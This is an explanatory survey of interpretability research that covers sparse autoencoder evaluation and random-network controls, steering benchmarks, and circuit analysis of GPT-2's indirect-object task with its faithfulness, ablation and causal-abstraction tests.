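A unit may score low because its description is poor, even if the unit itself is interpretable. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, therefore test latents without descriptions. A person or a language model sees five excerpts, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. On 105 latents from a small language model, people were correct 64% of the time, and 78% when the four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. The researchers themselves were the human judges. A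 language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, so it may be a reasonable substitute for people on this task.

They also tried sets of excerpts that all activated the same latent, four from one tenth of its range and one "intruder" from another. When the four were among the strongest and the intruder among the weakest, a language model picked out the intruder 51% of the time. This is direct evidence that strong and weak activations of a latent often differ in content, a difference that readers miss if they look only at the top examples.

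The test measures whether a latent's examples have something recognisable in common, without requiring anyone to describe it. It would not have prevented the BERT illusion. The top sentences for neuron 221 had an obvious common pattern within each dataset, so an intruder would probably have been easy to spot.

### What a description has to predict

To count as tested, a description must predict the unit's activation on inputs that were not used to write it, including inputs on which a wrong description would fail. For a unit described as "days of the week", a researcher could predict that it will be active on at least 90% of the uses of each of the seven names, whether in news, novels or questions. They could also predict that these names will make up at least 80% of the inputs that activate it, even weakly, and that it will stay inactive for near misses such as "weekend" and "March". The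 description should also predict the activations better than another unit's description does, and better than any rule that doesn't use the description.

A description that claims the network uses the unit to track the day must also predict the effect of changing the unit's value. Setting the unit to its value for "Monday" while the model reads "The day after Thursday is" should make "Tuesday" more likely, and by more than the same change to a random unit in the layer would.

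## Sparse autoencoder features compared with random controls

An accurate description of a latent specifies when it is active, but many researchers hoped that SAE latents would also be the concepts the network itself uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote an earlier paper's aim to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might make it possible to check that a model will never lie. Readable latents seemed to support this hope. To test how strongly they support it, researchers have looked for readable latents in networks that learned nothing and in SAEs with random parts.

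### What an SAE optimises

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of latent activations z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder stores a direction dⱼ for each latent and adds up these directions, weighted by z, to rebuild the original activations:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b,

where b is a constant vector. In the standard design, training minimises the average over many inputs of

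loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most latents at zero.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 4. An SAE with latents for the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild this with latent activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single latent for the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If the combination is common, training favours the single latent. (Many newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU switches off any latent below a learned threshold.)

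The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and using only a few concepts at a time. If so, every activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions, and an SAE that accurately reconstructs activations from a few directions should find the network's concept directions. The SAE's loss doesn't reward readability, so when Bricken and colleagues found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms in 2023, the readability of those latents looked like independent confirmation of this argument.

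But short sums lower the loss whether or not the network uses their parts. If the first unit above stood for "bridge" and the second for "fog", and the network handled them separately, a latent for "foggy bridge" would still reduce the loss. Most words are also rare, and each means something, so readable latents could come from the text instead of from anything the network learned about it.

### SAEs trained on random networks

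Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this possibility with the kind of control that Adebayo and colleagues had used for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- one with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
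- one with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens;
- the model as it was before any training.

Another control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a stable representation.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, descriptions for the trained and random networks got similar scores, while those for the control with unstable tokens stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar. The random versions scored relatively low for the smallest models, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

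They did find a measure that separates the networks. For each latent, they took its strongest examples and computed the share p(t) of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but it tended to be lower in random networks, where the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

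A description can make a latent sound more abstract than its examples show. The language model described one latent from a random network as responding to nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, but in the three examples printed in the paper, the latent is active only on the word "tasks".

High entropy alone does not indicate quality. The control with unstable tokens also had high entropy, but its latents were active on many unrelated tokens and their descriptions scored poorly. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Averaging the scores hides these latents among the many that respond to single words.

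Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess data is very different from language. The word "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The concept also isn't written in any single move of the game record, so a network has to infer it from the position.

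One explanation for the similar scores is that random networks preserve structure in their input. Suppose a token's vector is a short sum of concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. A random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find latents that track them. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

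On this account, the SAE correctly detects information about the words in the random network's activations. But similar results from trained and random networks cannot show what training added. The same is true of saliency maps that mark the same digit before and after randomisation.

Other researchers have blamed the scoring. A latent that responds to one word is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so a dictionary of single words can score as well as a dictionary of concepts. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks, and they recommend random networks as a routine control. The objection is a good defence of SAEs, but it also implies that a high average score is weak evidence for learned concepts.

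### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) began with artificial activations whose true features were known. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so they had enough capacity to recover every feature. In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others.

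All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries) recovered only 7–9%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. An SAE can miss nearly all rare features and still explain much of the variance, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations in this setup.

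When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance, so rarity does not fully explain why autoencoders miss features.

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
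- a frozen encoder, whose random weights fix the pattern each latent responds to;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where chance is 0.50. Causal editing replaces latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

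| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single control matches them on all three. The close matches on interpretability (0.88 in the body of the paper) and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing figure comes from the fully frozen decoder. An SAE with completely fixed directions falls well short of trained SAEs on reconstruction and causal editing.

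The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the range that the latents can reach, but a latent can still move towards it. If r is a latent's random start and f is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity with the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and fixing the directions lowered it to 0.55, so the permitted movement seems to matter.

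Interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls have a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control for interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

The causal editing score is also hard to interpret when it is close to 0.5. It averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In another layer of Gemma and in one layer of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. One control on Llama explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485. Near-ties in these layers are therefore not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

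Over three training runs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so it is too strong to say that the controls match trained SAEs. The evidence against probing as a way to evaluate SAEs is still convincing, since SAEs with a frozen decoder achieve most of the trained SAEs' improvement over chance. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

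### An audit of the benchmarks

These comparisons are useful only if the measures behind them are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and recommends abandoning two, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Both switch off the latents most closely associated with some property and record the effect on probes. In TPP, switching off the latents should lower the accuracy of the probe for one class, such as a profession, without affecting the probes for other classes. In SCR, it should remove a bias that a probe has learned, for example from data in which all the doctors are men.

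With 500 latents switched off, both the SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin also tested the scores on artificial activations with known features. At the usual setting of ten latents, the TPP score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's latents matched the true features. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

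Probing did better in this test, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on most tasks that the SAEs had room to learn. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it did not reliably separate similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

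Average interpretability scores were repeatable, unlike the scores of single latents. Over five scorings of the same SAE, the average had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. However, Chanin could not compare interpretability or causal editing with known features, because both tests need real language. The soft-frozen control came closest to a trained SAE on these two measures.

### Different features from different training runs

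If an SAE found the network's own list of concepts, a second SAE trained on the same network should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

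Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection, yet the other SAE had no similar latent. Shared latents scored better on average.

Low overlap could mean that the latents are artefacts, or that each SAE finds a different part of a longer list of concepts. If a network had 400,000 concepts and every SAE found a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share about a third. But more training runs should then find most of the missing latents. With a 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% of latents would remain unmatched after comparison with eight other SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose made this comparison on Pythia 160M, about 35% remained unmatched. Rarely active latents were the least likely to recur. Either the network has a very large number of rare concepts,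 or many of these latents depend on the random initialisation.

Standard SAEs trained with the penalty on total activation shared more latents than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ones on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of latents were shared. But TopK SAEs were the best at recovering artificial features, so neither result shows which design to trust on a real network.

High overlap between SAEs can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Another group had found matching latents in adjacent layers of the Gemma models, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues observed that most directions in one SAE were still close to their random starting directions after its reconstruction had nearly stopped improving.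 Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of the network's features.

### Simple baselines and the AxBench dispute

If usefulness is the standard for SAEs, they have to beat simpler methods at some task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The concepts came from public descriptions of SAE latents, with 500 for each of four layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

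The difference-in-means baseline subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Adding this difference to the model's activations steers the model. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

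| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions of the latents partly explain the SAEs' weak results. The supervised methods learned each concept from labelled examples, whereas the SAE results depended on whether the description fitted the latent. Using labelled texts to choose the latent removed most of the gap in detection, but it only brought SAEs level with a classifier that counts words and did not improve steering.

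*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested probes that used SAE latents. According to Chanin's summary, these probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. One might expect a ready-made dictionary of concepts to help most in these conditions. Poor descriptions of the latents cannot explain the results, because probes learn from labelled data and don't need descriptions.

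Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs steer much better with better labels. They compared latents' activity on Stack Exchange posts with the tags users had given those posts, such as "baseball". They removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, the latents chosen from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

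The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts and the SAE score came from new ones. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it with their own labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. They did not rerun LoRA or difference-in-means, which might also have improved.

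Their results are better evidence that some latents have the effects their labels imply. Ratings for including the concept were almost as high with steering as with prompting, and leaving out the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. But the researchers chose these latents from dictionaries of about 131,000, so some may be lucky matches, a possibility Korznikov and colleagues raised about probing. The paper does not repeat the selection on an SAE with a frozen decoder, which would show how well the best 50 of its random directions can steer.

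## Circuits tested by intervention

Steering with a latent shows that one direction can change a model's output, but not how the model produces its output without intervention. A circuit is a claim about which components produce that output, what each one does and how they pass information to each other. Researchers test it by changing components and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

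### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences that contain two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple method is to discard the name that appears twice and output the other.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, a block of units that processes each word separately. Every head and MLP reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. From the final total, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Wang and colleagues measured the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about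 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

Wang and colleagues' main tool was a form of activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with an example in which a researcher stores a component's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. But the inserted activation affects everything downstream, so the result does not show which route the information took. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. They started at the output and worked backwards.

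They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Its three main groups correspond to the steps of the simple method:

- duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where;
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the last word, where it steers attention away from the repeated name;
- name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Further tests supported these roles. When Wang and colleagues fed a name through one of the three name movers, that name was among the head's top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads consistently lowered the model's score for the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

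If the model relies on detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the right name as well should also confuse it. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. In a control where the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

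### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit without the rest of the model, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. They considered the circuit faithful if its average logit difference was close to the full model's. The circuit's was 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

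The MLPs stayed in place throughout. Removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads explain how attention moves the names around but don't cover everything the model needs.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over their function, and the researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Such compensation is known as self-repair. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's finding that the extent of self-repair varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues also compare it to zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. An ablation therefore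 measures a component's contribution together with the response of everything downstream, so a small effect does not show that the component was idle.

Faithfulness cannot reveal missing backups, because a circuit without them can still do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the circuit and the model should remain similar after both lose K:

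|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tested a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A search that added one head at a time to maximise the difference reached 3.09, almost the model's entire original score. The circuit therefore leaves out something important, and most of the sets that showed this had no recognisable meaning.

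Minimality requires that removing any head affects the circuit's performance, at least when certain other heads have already been removed. All 26 heads passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, and the researchers could choose which other heads to remove first.

The researchers also compared the circuit with a simpler baseline that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer. The baseline's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so the baseline was the better explanation by faithfulness alone. Tests with random sets quickly showed that the baseline was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

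### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how the test is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the method used to test the indirect-object circuit.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but they tested it by replacing heads' entire outputs. Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, which matches the claim better. The median score rose to well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word instead of only the words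 outside the circuit. Scores rose with the number of sentences in the average.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences for two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.25/3.5, or 93%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

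Scores for individual sentences varied widely under every method. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, because the percentage grows very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that matches the model only on average may be too strong on some sentences and too weak on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the heads that supply it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit doesn't need those heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task is not fully defined until someone specifies the ablation. But not every difference can be justified this way. The claim about the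 26 heads doesn't specify how many sentences to average over, so a score that depends on that number partly reflects how the test was run.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A score of 87% also has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
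- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it.

The tests were applied to six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. The others included the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text; the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code; and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

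| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the greater-than and indirect-object circuits come from GPT-2 small. The others come from much smaller models, so the circuits that did best are also the easiest to describe completely.

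The indirect-object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion but failed the one used by Shi and colleagues. The results differ because Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could first remove other heads to make a small contribution visible, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single connections in the intact circuit. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

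The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much, so a failure can reflect a small difference. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers detected no deviation, and they did not study how often the tests miss one.

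Shi and colleagues therefore added easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This shows that the discovered circuits are not arbitrary, but the test is easy to pass, since a random circuit can fail just because it lacks one essential connection. The researchers also tested removing each circuit. When they replaced activations with those from altered sentences, removing either circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. This effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead, and they conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

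### Testing what the components compute

All these tests check which components matter, but they do not establish what those components do. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A stricter test requires using the proposed role to predict the result of an intervention.

Chan and colleagues introduced one such test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher states what information each component carries, then replaces its activation with one from any other input where that information is the same. Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. Then replacing their activations in the sentence about Mary and John with those from "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob handed a ball to" should not reduce performance, because the second name is the repeated one in both. If performance falls,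 the heads must carry something else. This claim would probably fail, since Wang and colleagues found that the heads also carry the identity of the repeated name, although the position matters more.

In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every route from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

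Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a network and a proposed algorithm give the same answer after the same change to their intermediate results. Suppose an algorithm first determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. For "Mary and John … John", it answers "Mary". If the result of its first step is replaced with the one from "John and Mary … John", it answers "John". The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations and checks whether the network also answers "John". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, write that an algorithm with 100% IIA is a faithful explanation of the network under the interventions performed.

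### The subspace illusion

A network may store the position of a name in a direction that mixes many units. Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such directions by gradient descent. It adjusts a direction v until patching along it changes the answers as the algorithm predicts. If h is the current activation vector and h′ the one from the other input, patching along v gives

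h + ((h′ − h) · v) v,

where v has length 1. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Their simplest example has three hidden units, which turn an input x into

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network returns its input. Unit h₃ carries the signal. Unit h₁ also records the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ has a connection but is always zero. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂:

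1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), they differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding that difference along v raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which cannot affect the output, and writes part of it into h₂, which no ordinary input activates. Replacing h₃ would have had the same effect, so v misleadingly appears to carry the input.

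Each MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries the position of the names, both in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that had no effect on later computation. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the model has no preference between the names on average, and a larger reduction means that it prefers the wrong name.

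| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All activations of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did not move the answer towards the wrong name at all. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so the method can also find directions that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues link the illusion to fact editing in language models, where earlier work had found that an edit could succeed in a layer that did not seem to store the fact. Such an edit may create a new pathway instead of changing an existing one.

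Wu and colleagues, who include developers of the search method, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks really distribute information, and that the test for illusions also rejects directions that are plainly genuine. In the three-unit network, the part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

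That figure comes from using the vector at its original length, which is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but expect it to strengthen their objection. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles. The evidence from GPT-2 has less of this weakness, because a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components.

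Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the MLP switched only 4% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in logit difference can indeed reflect a very small change in probability. For example, the logit difference falls by about 50% if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in Makelov and colleagues' data, GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a 46.7% reduction in logit difference would lower them to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect.

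A low IIA also does not show that a component is irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues searched single heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including the two S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified there. Those two heads together scored under 20%. A component that supplies a third of a signal may never switch an answer alone. The two groups agree that this MLP is a poor place to look for the position of the names. The safest way to reach that conclusion is to report both measures and also patch the whole component.

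### Two paths, either of which suffices

Backup heads and dormant directions both raise the question of whether the evidence can single out one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, illustrates the problem with a network that has two internal units. Let X be 1 if a sentence contains a question mark, which happens 30% of the time. Units A and B each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if A or B is 1.

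As with the two dog-detecting units in the discussion of selective neurons, switching off either unit alone changes nothing. Someone who looked for a faithful circuit, with all units outside it set to zero, would get these results:

| Circuit | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs when A is forced to 1 | Wrong outputs when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 70% |
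| B only | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that no preference that treats the two units alike can break it. The evidence therefore does not identify a unique explanation. Worse, preferring small circuits excludes the only circuit that describes the whole network.

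The last two columns show how further interventions help. Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1 for every sentence. A circuit with only B predicts no change, so it is wrong for the 70% of sentences without a question mark. Only the circuit with both units is right in every case. Wang and colleagues used a similar example of two parallel circuits to motivate completeness, and their criterion gives the same answer here. If we remove A from both the network and the circuit with only A, the network still works but the circuit does not.

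### Many explanations for small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity in trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

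Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly, and that a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations of its units. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs would output 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. They also tested two candidate algorithms by IIA, and each reached a perfect score in several different places in the network.

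These explanations contradict each other about the intermediate steps or where those steps happen. IIA therefore does not guarantee a unique answer, even though it settles the example with A and B. The networks were tiny, though, and XOR has only four possible inputs. A richer task gives more opportunities to rule out candidate explanations, but a larger network has far more candidates, too many to check.

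*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem becomes extreme when researchers allow more flexible maps between a network and an algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to rotate the activations before swapping some of them, but the formal definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, does not require the map to be linear. The paper proves that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

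The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. After a swap, the map only has to return activations that lead the rest of the network to the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In experiments, too, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on the indirect-object task when the maps were flexible. Small trained models that could not do the task also reached 100% or close to it. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they do not always do so. A tighter restriction makes researchers less likely to find mechanisms that are not there,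 but more likely to miss real ones.

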